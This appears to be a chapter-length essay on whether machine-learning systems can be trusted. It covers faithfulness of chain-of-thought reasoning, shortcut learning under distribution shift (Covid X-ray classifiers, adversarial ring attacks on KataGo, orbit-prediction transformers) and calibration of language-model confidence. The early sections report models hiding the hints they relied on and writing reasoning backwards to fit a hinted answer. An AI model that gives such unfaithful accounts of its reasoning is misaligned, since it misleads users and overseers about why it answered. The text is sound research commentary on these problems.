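Someone who reads only one chain would therefore usually see no mention of the hint. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't prove that the steps are made up. But for a user who wants to know whether the model worked out the answer or deferred to a professor, the omission matters in either case. (Deferring to the professor could be perfectly reasonable. The model would just need to mention that it had done so.)

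### Changing the steps

Researchers can also edit a chain to see whether the answer depends on it. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains short, added mistakes to them and reworded them. The effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks, so a model may rely on its written steps for one kind of problem and hardly use them for another.

Models sometimes make a mistake in their written reasoning and then carry on as if they hadn't made it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. A model might wrongly write that the longest side is 16 cm, and then add 5, 12 and 13 to get the correct perimeter of 30 cm. The 13 didn't come from the written calculation, so the model must have got it some other way. Research they cite found such silent corrections in models' reasoning about maths problems.

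Deleting a step from a model's written reasoning, like ablating a redundant component, can leave the answer unchanged even if the model normally uses what was removed. For example, a model that normally gets 12 as the square root of 144 from the line "144 = 12 × 12" may recall it when that line is deleted. A changed answer can also mislead, because the edited chain may be so unlike anything the model would write that the strangeness of the text changes the answer.

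The position of a step in the chain also seems to matter. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes research in which corrupting a step stopped affecting the answer about 70–85% of the way through. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes an experiment in which probes showed that models had settled on an answer early but kept writing as if they were still working it out. Even so, if changes before the 70% mark do affect the answer, much of the chain contributes to it. Some of the later text may check the answer, which can give a reader more reason to accept it even if that text didn't help produce it.

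A step can pass these tests and still misrepresent the grounds. In research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote that a cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. An attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because that would lead to 4. If someone had changed the 0.8 to 0.6, the model might well have answered 3, so the step would have looked like a genuine ground. But the hint had produced the step, and the text contained no sign of that.

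### When writing makes the answer worse

Writing out reasoning doesn't always make language models more accurate. In 2024 Ryan Liu and colleagues tested models on six tasks like those psychologists had found people do worse at when they deliberate. The models were clearly less accurate on three of the tasks when they wrote out their steps, and the results on the other three were mixed.

In one of the three tasks, the model saw strings of letters generated by hidden rules and had to decide whether new strings followed the same rules. The other two were recognising faces and learning labels for objects when the obvious rule had exceptions. The largest drop in accuracy was 36.3 percentage points, between GPT-4o answering directly and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Because these are different models, written reasoning may not explain the whole drop, but models also did worse on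 these tasks when the only change was a request to reason first.

A plausible explanation is that the direct answer combines many weak cues, while the written version has to rely on a few rules that the model can put into words. If so, the written steps lower accuracy because the answer depends on them. Recognising an author's style may be similar, and a model might identify Kelsey Piper's prose less accurately if it first had to list the features of her writing.

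These were 2024 models, and the effect may be smaller or larger in current ones. Young cites a later study by Wu and colleagues in which accuracy rose as chains got longer, then fell when they became too long. A reliabilist should therefore favour written reasoning for a long series of shuffles and direct answers for some kinds of recognition, and would need to test each task to know which is better.

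### What a reader can check

Some advantages of explicit reasoning don't depend on faithfulness. If a model writes that the triangle's longest side is $\sqrt{5^2 + 12^2} = 13$ and that $5 + 12 + 13 = 30$, a reader can check each line and have a proof without trusting the model. The proof holds even if the model remembered the answer and made up the steps to fit it. The reader has better grounds than someone who sees only "30 cm", even if writing the steps leaves the model itself no better justified.

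Checking the steps can also reveal an error caused by something they don't mention. Suppose the prompt falsely states that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, and the model copies the total without saying so. A reader can find the mistake by adding the numbers, even without knowing about the false statement.

This works because the steps prove the answer. In medicine, the available facts often support more than one diagnosis, and a doctor could check every sentence of an argument for one of them without finding an error. If the model would have written an equally convincing argument for a different diagnosis after a different hint, the argument is weak evidence for the one it chose. Suppose it writes something convincing 90% of the time when its diagnosis is right and also 90% of the time when it is wrong. The ratio that measures the strength of the evidence is then

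$$\frac{P(\text{convincing} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{convincing} \mid \text{wrong})} = \frac{0.9}{0.9} = 1,$$

so the fact that the argument is convincing shouldn't change the doctor's confidence at all. She may still learn something from the facts it mentions. To learn why the model preferred this diagnosis, she needs the steps to be faithful.

Anyone who wants to use the steps to predict how the model will behave on another patient, or to correct it, also needs the steps to be faithful. Changing a step that had no effect on the answer won't fix the next answer. An access internalist needs faithful steps too, since the model's answer has to be based on them. A chain of thought can add computing power without being fully faithful, because its steps have to carry information that the answer uses but can leave out other influences.

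Many researchers assume, without testing, that a model's written steps are faithful, meaning that they show how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. They estimate that 21.7% built their methods or safety arguments on this assumption, including 14 of the 35 papers on medicine.

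## Where learned shortcuts fail

A network can answer almost every test question correctly and still do badly once people use it. The usual reason is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the network's training inputs and the inputs it receives in use. Some shifts are harmless because the learned method also works on the new inputs. Others make a cue misleading, produce rare cases that a heuristic doesn't cover, or require something that training never scored.

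### How much accuracy a shift can cost

Suppose a classifier relies on a spurious cue. It is right on 98% of cases where the cue holds and on 30% of cases where it doesn't. If the cue holds in a share $p$ of all cases, the classifier's overall accuracy is

$$A(p) = 0.98p + 0.30(1 - p).$$

When the cue holds in 95% of cases, the classifier is right 94.6% of the time. When it holds in only half, accuracy drops to 64%, although the network has not changed. Accuracy on a test set from the same source as the training data would still be 94.6%, so people who rely on that test would have no warning of the drop.

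A classifier that relies on the cue can still be the better choice. It is more reliable than a rival that ignores the cue and is right 90% of the time everywhere, as long as the cue holds in more than about 88% of cases. Someone who cares only about reliability should therefore want to know $p$ for the setting where people will use the classifier. In practice, $p$ is often unknown because nobody has identified the cue. The formula also assumes that the 98% and the 30% stay the same, but a new setting may change those too.

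### Covid in chest X-rays

In 2020, several research groups reported networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) pointed out in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that many of these groups had taken their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore correlated perfectly with the diagnosis.

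To find out how much this mattered, DeGrave and colleagues trained their own networks in the same way. Their first collection of X-rays imitated the published ones. Its 112,120 negative X-rays came from a single American hospital, and its positive ones came from an online repository of 408 X-rays, many cropped from figures in scientific papers. They designed a second collection to be fairer. Its 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive X-rays all came from the Valencia region of Spain, but the negative ones came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two groups dated from different periods.

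They tested each network on new X-rays from its own sources and on X-rays from the other collection. DeGrave and colleagues report the results as AUCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Training data | AUC on the same sources | AUC on the other collection |
|---|---|---|
| American hospital and online repository | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first network kept about half of its advantage over chance, since $(0.76 - 0.5)/(0.992 - 0.5) \approx 0.53$. The second kept about 40%, so taking all the X-rays from one region hadn't solved the problem.

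A drop like this doesn't prove that a network relied on spurious cues. The X-rays from scientific papers probably showed unusually clear signs of disease, but the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Spanish X-rays, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid. The drop remained, both after this change and when they used simpler networks, which some researchers had expected to be less likely to pick up such cues.

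They then looked for the cues, starting with *saliency maps*, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm, and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources.

A saliency map covers one image at a time, so the researchers also trained a pair of networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and the reverse. Comparing each X-ray with its altered version shows what distinguishes the two groups. The networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of Covid, but they also added or removed letters and changed the brightness of the borders. The original classifiers reliably gave the altered X-rays the opposite diagnosis, so the changes must have included most of what those classifiers used.

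DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays by hand. When they swapped the letters on a positive and a negative image, the predicted probability for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive image's probability fell only from 99.995% to about 99%, presumably because other cues still supported the diagnosis. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size generally had much less effect. In another X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the probability from about 1 in 76,000 to just under 1%.

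These edits are the most convincing part of the study, because a letter on an X-ray has no medical connection to Covid. The finding that the cues account for most of the networks' performance is less precise, since an AUC doesn't divide neatly into shares. DeGrave and colleagues also tested imitations of the published networks rather than the originals. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where they worked, reported that several hospitals had installed at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, possibly only for research. One of the researchers thought that clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent. The final version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

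### Rings of stones

In the board game Go, two players place stones on a grid and capture groups of the opponent's stones by surrounding them. The best programs have been far stronger than any human for years. One of them, KataGo, combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that examines possible continuations. It learned mostly by playing against itself.

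Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program, an *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions before each move, which is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home equipment, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

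The adversary loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges the ring, often estimating its own chance of winning at 99% until a move or so before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

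People had played and studied with KataGo for about three years without anyone exploiting this weakness, as far as Wang and colleagues know. Large rings are presumably rare in ordinary games, so a method that misjudges them loses very little in training. In the formula above, $p$ is close to 1 when KataGo plays itself or an ordinary opponent. An opponent who knows about the rings can produce one in nearly every game and push $p$ towards 0. Even a long record against ordinary opponents is therefore a poor guide to how KataGo will do against an opponent who knows about the rings.

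It isn't clear why KataGo misjudges the rings. Its developer suggested that the network learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails for large groups. If so, the method is similar to that of the invented adder, which checks only three columns for a carry. He thought the cause might be the type of network, which builds up its output from small neighbouring regions of the board. To test this, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a strong Go program based on a transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of the board directly. A version of the ring attack beat it too. They suspect that self-play training is the cause, since a program whose only opponent is a copy of itself may never explore such positions.

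Tseng and colleagues also tested two ways of training the weakness away. In the first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, a small share of the practice games start from positions with rings. In the second, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. Each defence worked well against the attacks it had been trained on. They then trained new adversaries against the defended programs:

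| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of May 2024, after practice with rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| The same program and adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| The transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

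All of these attacks used some version of the ring. The defences helped, because most win rates were below the original 97%, and one adversary was nearly useless once the program searched further. But the separately trained adversary took less than 5% of the computation that went into the program it beat at 512 positions.

The new rings differed from the old ones in size, location and the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues say that humans find these differences subtle and can defend against every version about equally easily. The programs learned to handle particular rings without learning a general rule. Their moves in these positions weren't safe in the earlier sense, even when they happened to be right.

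### Planets without gravity

A network can also predict accurately on every input of the kind it was trained on, yet fail at a related task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the next positions of a sun and its planets from their past positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions.

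In the simulations, the planets obeyed Newton's law of gravity, which says that the force between a planet and its sun is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. To see whether the network had picked up anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to output the force on a planet. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. A simple method that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities did well with the same sample, so the task was feasible.

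In a larger experiment, Vafa and colleagues ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's predicted forces. For five samples of solar systems, it returned five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which leaves out distance. They conclude that the network behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. It may be safer to conclude that its predictions followed no simple law, because a program that has to return some formula will return an arbitrary one if nothing simple fits.

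They ran a similar test on networks trained on Othello games. They labelled each board position 0 or 1 at random, trained a network further on 100 examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different series of moves that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer that had learned to play scored 0.70 and an untrained one scored 0.71, so learning the game hadn't helped. Learning the game did improve the four other types of network on this measure, but it made all five types worse at giving different labels to different boards.

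This seems to conflict with the evidence that an Othello network represents the board and uses it to choose moves. Vafa and colleagues found a likely explanation when they trained a network to output the whole board. The boards it produced were often wrong but still often had the right legal moves. The networks also tended to treat two different boards alike if both boards allowed the same moves. A network may therefore keep the information it needs to predict moves in a form that is of little use for anything else.

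### Kepler's method and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit result depends on how Vafa and colleagues set up their network. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. It had to learn the geometry of space from examples, but learned it only roughly. Because it couldn't measure distances well, it could hardly work out a force that depends on them.

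Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used ordinary continuous coordinates instead, and added random noise to the training inputs so that the network would learn to cope with its own small errors. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. Newton's laws make two enough. If $\vec r_i$ is the planet's position at step $i$ and $\Delta t$ is the short time between steps, then approximately

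$$\vec r_{i+1} \approx 2\vec r_i - \vec r_{i-1} - \frac{GM\,\vec r_i}{|\vec r_i|^3}\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $M$ is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. For a planet on a circular orbit with $GM = 1$, a radius of 1 and steps of 0.2, the formula takes it from (1, 0) to (0.9799, 0.1987), when the true position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

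A linear probe could read the force from the network's activations with an $R^2$ (the share of variation accounted for) of about 0.999 when the network could use only two positions, and about 0.9 when it could use 100. The pattern reversed for the dimensions of the planet's ellipse, with an $R^2$ of about 0.9 for two positions and about 0.998 for 100. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues conclude that the network with 100 positions works as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did, by fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing it.

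This is good evidence that the set-up affects what a network learns, but it doesn't show that a transformer has learned the law of gravity. The network may not use the force that the probe found. Acceleration is a simple combination of three successive positions, so the force will be available in almost any network that accurately predicts the third position from the other two. Every orbit in the data also had the same sun, so the network might fail for a heavier star. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues also didn't repeat the test in which Vafa and colleagues trained their network to predict forces.

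The ellipse method is better than the comparison with Newton suggests. It gave smaller errors than the force method, probably because the force method uses only two positions, so small errors in them matter a great deal. Continuing the ellipse is an exact shortcut for a planet that nothing else disturbs. If another star passed close by, the planet would leave its ellipse and the method would fail, but someone who knew the law of gravity could add the second star's pull. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues speculate, plausibly, that networks that compute forces will do better in unfamiliar situations.

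### Which failures go away

Some failures are easy to fix once someone finds them. Before the ring attack, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. They then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. Small networks trained to add numbers also mostly stopped failing on long chains of carries once researchers gave them a second layer and extra examples.

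The two repairs worked because the researchers could specify the whole class of bad cases. Long chains of carries have an exact definition, so it is easy to generate thousands of them. Nobody has found an equally effective way to cover every kind of ring.

Language models have similar failures. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yan and others in which language models made inconsistent predictions about a molecule depending on the notation used, though a chemist would regard the notations as different names for the same thing. Llama 3.1 8B also had trouble with larger numbers when it answered questions about months. More training on addition might not have helped, because the model often had the right sum. These results are for particular models, and newer ones may not have the same weaknesses.

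### Shortcuts that survive a shift

Many shortcuts keep working on data from new sources. The networks that predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the eye lost little accuracy at another hospital, except on patients with disease at the fovea. A network that counts the presses of a light switch will be right on sequences from any source, provided it has learned which totals are odd.

Spurious cues can still work at a different hospital, which makes them harder to detect. DeGrave and colleagues found that, in X-rays from the other collection, networks could still recognise a patient's sex and whether the beam had passed through the body from front to back. If more men than women have Covid in both places, a network that uses sex as a cue will do better than chance in both without using any information from the lungs. Such cues may therefore account for some of the 0.76 that their network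 scored elsewhere. A successful test at another hospital is good evidence that a network will work at similar hospitals, but weaker evidence that it has learned to recognise the disease.

A network can also recognise a feature in a new place without being able to rely on it there. In the Valencia collection, 58.1% of X-rays from the Covid source had the front-to-back view, compared with 4.7% from the other source. In the collection with the American hospital, the proportions were 26% and 40%. A network that learned in Valencia to treat this view as a sign of Covid could recognise it perfectly in the other collection and be misled by it.

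Explicit procedures also fail when conditions change. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance software failed at higher velocities even though its engineers could read every line. Newton's law of gravity is about as explicit as a method can be, but it gives a slightly wrong orbit for Mercury. Physicists could explain the planet's motion only with general relativity.

KataGo's search is also a kind of explicit reasoning, because it works through possible moves and replies one at a time. More search made the ring attack less successful, but the attack still worked when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. The search relies on the network to judge the positions it reaches, so a mistaken judgment about rings can spoil an orderly analysis. A chain of thought could have the same problem if each written step depended on a faulty heuristic.

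### What predicts failure

None of these networks can explain its outputs, whether it fails or not. That includes the orbit network that uses ellipses, the one from which probes can read the force, and the light-switch networks that count presses and look for blanks. Knowing that a network can't explain its outputs therefore doesn't help a user predict whether it will fail.

The way people assembled the training data is more informative. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks each designed to detect one kind of cue, such as the sharpness or contrast of an X-ray. If such a network can tell Covid X-rays from others better than chance, the dataset contains that cue. The researchers found both cues in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets assembled by medical professionals. One of those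 three was the source of the positive X-rays in DeGrave and colleagues' Valencia collection, where networks still exploited some cue. A dataset can pass these tests because nobody has built a detector for the cue it contains, and combining two good datasets can create a cue that neither had.

It also helps to know which kinds of input were rare in training and who will choose the inputs once the system is in use. A weakness that affects one game in a million is unimportant to someone who plays KataGo for practice, but an opponent who looks for it can exploit it in every game. Years of ordinary use had not revealed the rings, and Wang and colleagues found them by training a program to search for weaknesses. If a system will face people with a reason to defeat it, such a search is a better guide than its average accuracy.

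Finally, users should ask whether a network's training rewarded what they want from it. The orbit network predicted positions very well but forces poorly. In Vafa and colleagues' Othello experiments, the networks that did better on the test with random labels were also better at learning new tasks about the board, such as judging which player had more discs. A short trial on a related task can therefore reveal a limitation that doesn't show up on the original task.

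None of these studies compared systems that differed only in their ability to report, so that ability might still predict how well a system handles unfamiliar kinds of choice. Researchers could test this with the paired adapters that Atkinson and colleagues trained, by checking whether the adapter that reports accurately does better on such choices than the other one in its pair.

Explicit rules have a clear advantage once someone has found a failure. A Go teacher can tell a beginner to watch out for large rings of stones, and the beginner can apply the advice to rings of any shape. KataGo's developer could give the network that advice only through examples, and after each new set of examples the network still misjudged other rings.

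## Whether a model can tell when its shortcut is failing

Someone who knows why she believes something can notice when the reason no longer holds. If she expects a shop to be open because it is Tuesday and then sees that it is Wednesday, she will check the opening hours. This is probably the best practical argument for access internalism. A network that can't state its grounds seems unable to notice when they stop applying.

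A system might detect that its shortcut is failing without being able to state anything. The invented adder is right on 99.9% of ordinary sums and 5% of sums with a long chain of carries. Suppose it also outputs a confidence, and a few of its neurons respond to consecutive columns that each add up to 9. It could then report 99.9% confidence for ordinary sums and 5% for long chains, even though it couldn't describe carrying. Real networks have some of this ability, but it is much less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of question.

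### Measuring confidence

A system is *calibrated* if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level. To measure how far a system falls short of this, researchers sort its answers into bands by confidence and calculate the *expected calibration error*:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|.$$

Here $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall in band $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of those that are right, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 95% confidence and gets 90% of them right, and gives 40 answers with 70% confidence and gets half of them right. Then

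$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.20 = 0.11,$$

so its confidence is off by 11 percentage points on average.

A low ECE doesn't show that a system can tell when it is failing. If the adder reported 98% confidence for every sum, its ECE would be almost zero because it is right 98% of the time overall, yet it would report the same confidence for the long chains it nearly always gets wrong. If an accountant then used it on sums of which 40% had long chains, its accuracy would fall to 62% and its ECE would rise to 0.36. The version that reports 5% confidence for long chains and 99.9% for other sums would stay calibrated in both cases.

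Researchers therefore also report the AUC, here the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one. An adder that always gives 98% has an AUC of only 0.5. A third measure, the *Brier score*, is the average squared difference between the confidence $p$ and the result $y$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer's real chance of being right is $q$, its expected score is

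$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p - y)^2\right] = (p - q)^2 + q(1 - q).$$

A lower score is better. The first term is zero only if the confidence matches the real chance. The second is never more than 0.25, so an average clearly above 0.25 means a system is badly calibrated.

### Predicting whether it knows

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights. When a question came with lettered options, the probabilities the largest model gave to the letters were well calibrated. Calibration got worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". Training a model to give answers that people prefer also distorted its probabilities, although raising the temperature mostly corrected this.

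In another experiment, the model answered a question and then judged whether its own answer was true. The probability it gave to "true" was poorly calibrated unless the prompt included examples of such judgments. Showing the model several of its other answers to the same question also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers.

They also trained the model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would get the answer right. For each trivia question, they collected 30 answers and trained an extra output to match the share that were correct. They then tried this output on other kinds of task, and compared it with a version trained on all four kinds:

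| Task | AUC, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on trivia only | AUC, trained on all four | Brier score, trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Completing stories | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing code | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |

The arithmetic row shows why one measure isn't enough. After training on trivia alone, the output was very good at separating the problems the model could solve from those it couldn't, but its probabilities were much less accurate than after training on arithmetic. For stories, it gave low probabilities almost everywhere. On unfamiliar tasks, it mostly erred towards too little confidence, which is usually the safer mistake. But the version trained on all four tasks was overconfident on a fifth, grade-school maths problems.

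Kadavath and colleagues point out that the model might be learning how hard a question is in general rather than what it knows. When they compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different data, each was only somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. General difficulty is a useful signal for trivia, but it would miss many failures of learned shortcuts, which often occur on inputs that people find easy. For example, people find a long chain of carries tedious but not difficult, and human Go players can see a ring of stones that KataGo misjudges.

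### Confidence in newer models

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that the probabilities a model gives to tokens and the confidence it states in words are not interchangeable. Either can be well calibrated when the other isn't, and most users see only the stated confidence.

The confidence a model states is usually too high. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, gave several kinds of question to 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die. On average, they put the probability of being within one year at 34.2%, but the real probability was 9.6%.

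This pattern could arise just because confidence follows accuracy only loosely, so that accuracy drops further than confidence when questions get harder. A failing shortcut could also cause it. Models sold as reasoning models were much better calibrated on the lifespan questions, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the others, so the gap between confidence and accuracy isn't inevitable.

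ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 somewhat newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, though one person is hardly a standard for humanity. Some questions were about things that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The better models tended to state 25% for these, which is the right figure for a blind guess among four options, and they actually guessed right more often than that. So they can at least recognise ignorance when it is obvious from the question.

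Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, which is what someone would get by guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. This doesn't by itself show that they were poorly calibrated, because a perfectly calibrated model that was right 70% of the time and stated 70% for every question would score 0.21, which is also worse than guessing. However, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which is worse than any calibrated model could score.

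A probe trained to predict from a model's activations whether its answer is right can sometimes be better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares the two in a forecasting model with 8 billion weights. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 93% were right only 70% of the time. The expected calibration error was 0.093 for stated confidence and 0.044 for the probe. But the two separated right forecasts from wrong ones about equally well (both AUCs were about 0.76), so a simple rule such as "read 93% as 70%" might have removed much of the difference in calibration.

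The evidence for hidden information is stronger where stated confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites research in which probes reached AUCs of 0.6–0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance. It calls this a readout failure, meaning that the information exists in the activations but doesn't reach the text. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reads an estimate of the model's accuracy from the activations, then changes the activations so that stated confidence matches the estimate. This improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

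These probes learned from answers that researchers had marked as right or wrong. A good probe therefore lets a user tell when the model is likely to fail, but the model may not be using the same information.

### When the questions change

A model's confidence is least reliable under distribution shift, when it matters most. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier research on image classifiers and other networks, in which calibration got worse under a shift even where accuracy partly held up. Larger networks tended to be more accurate and better calibrated.

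Language models' stated confidence also becomes less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of question. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model answers the same question several times, and the confidence it stated for its most common answer is averaged. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.18 on familiar kinds of question and 0.31 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training on stating confidence reduced these figures to 0.10 and 0.18, but the error was still nearly twice as high on unfamiliar questions.

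Token probabilities have a similar problem. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), they had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.14 when maths problems switched to other languages, and a correction based on whether the model's answers agree with each other reduced it to 0.08. Another version of the correction did well on familiar questions but was worse than no correction when the type of maths problem changed. It had apparently learned a spurious cue, a connection between probability and agreement that held only for the first set of questions.

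For the forecasting model, the probe stayed better calibrated than stated confidence on questions from two new sources. On questions from one of them, Al Jazeera, the AUC of stated confidence fell to 0.587. Adjusting the stated confidence values could not fix this, because confident forecasts were hardly more likely to be right than less confident ones. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning, improved calibration on some unfamiliar tasks but still describes the problem as challenging.

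### Familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) identified an internal signal that affects whether a model answers. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for sparse features that were active for only one of the two groups. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan", for example, and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same two features distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories.

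These features influence what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the feature for unknown names, the smaller model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the feature for known names, the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Strengthening the feature for unknown names also made later parts of the model attend less to the name, including parts that normally retrieve facts about it.

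When Ferrando and colleagues asked the same model whether it was sure it knew a particular name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Strengthening the features shifted these answers only slightly. This is fairly direct evidence that a model can have a signal of its own ignorance, one that can stop it from answering, without being able to report it reliably. Without any intervention, though, the model declined only some of the questions about unknown names, so it often failed to act on the signal.

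Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature in another small Gemma model that is active on text about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire remains under investigation. Its activity just before an answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73, which makes it a useful but far from dependable sign of error.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model", which traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, also describes a related mechanism in that model. Features for "can't answer" are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. If the user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name suppresses the refusal and the model answers "Basketball". If the user asks about Michael Batkin, an invented name, nothing suppresses the refusal and the model replies with an apology. When the researchers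 artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model answered the Batkin question with a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

The mechanism can also fail without anyone interfering. When asked to name a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous paper that he didn't write. When asked about a less well-known researcher, it replied that it couldn't name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the features for familiar names, which suppressed the refusal even though the model apparently didn't have a correct answer. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer about Karpathy too.

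The model thus seems to treat a familiar name as a sign that it can answer correctly. Familiarity and correct answers usually go together, but the check fails for obscure facts about famous people. By the standards of the earlier chapters, it is itself a partial heuristic. Such a check can catch some failures of other shortcuts, but nothing described so far would let the model detect when the check itself fails.

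(The interventions had to be quite strong to produce these effects, and some didn't work. Activating the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to stop the model answering about Michael Jordan, so the mechanism must have other parts.)

### Nurses, traders and networks

People are in a similar position with their intuitions. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to determine when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition and Klein much of his studying its successes, and they expected to disagree.

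They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through practice with quick, clear feedback. In one of their examples, nurses could tell that newborns were developing dangerous infections before blood tests showed it. The nurses couldn't explain how at first, but interviews about particular cases revealed the cues. Some weren't in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. By contrast, a trader's hunch about a share price deserves little trust, because any valid public cue would already have affected the price.

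Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds. Intuitions from skill and from a crude rule of thumb feel the same, so the safe way to judge an intuition is to examine the environment and the person's history of learning. They also say that experts can often spot an unusual situation, as when a doctor notices that a case fits no familiar category, but that even experts are not good at working out by introspection what their judgments rest on.

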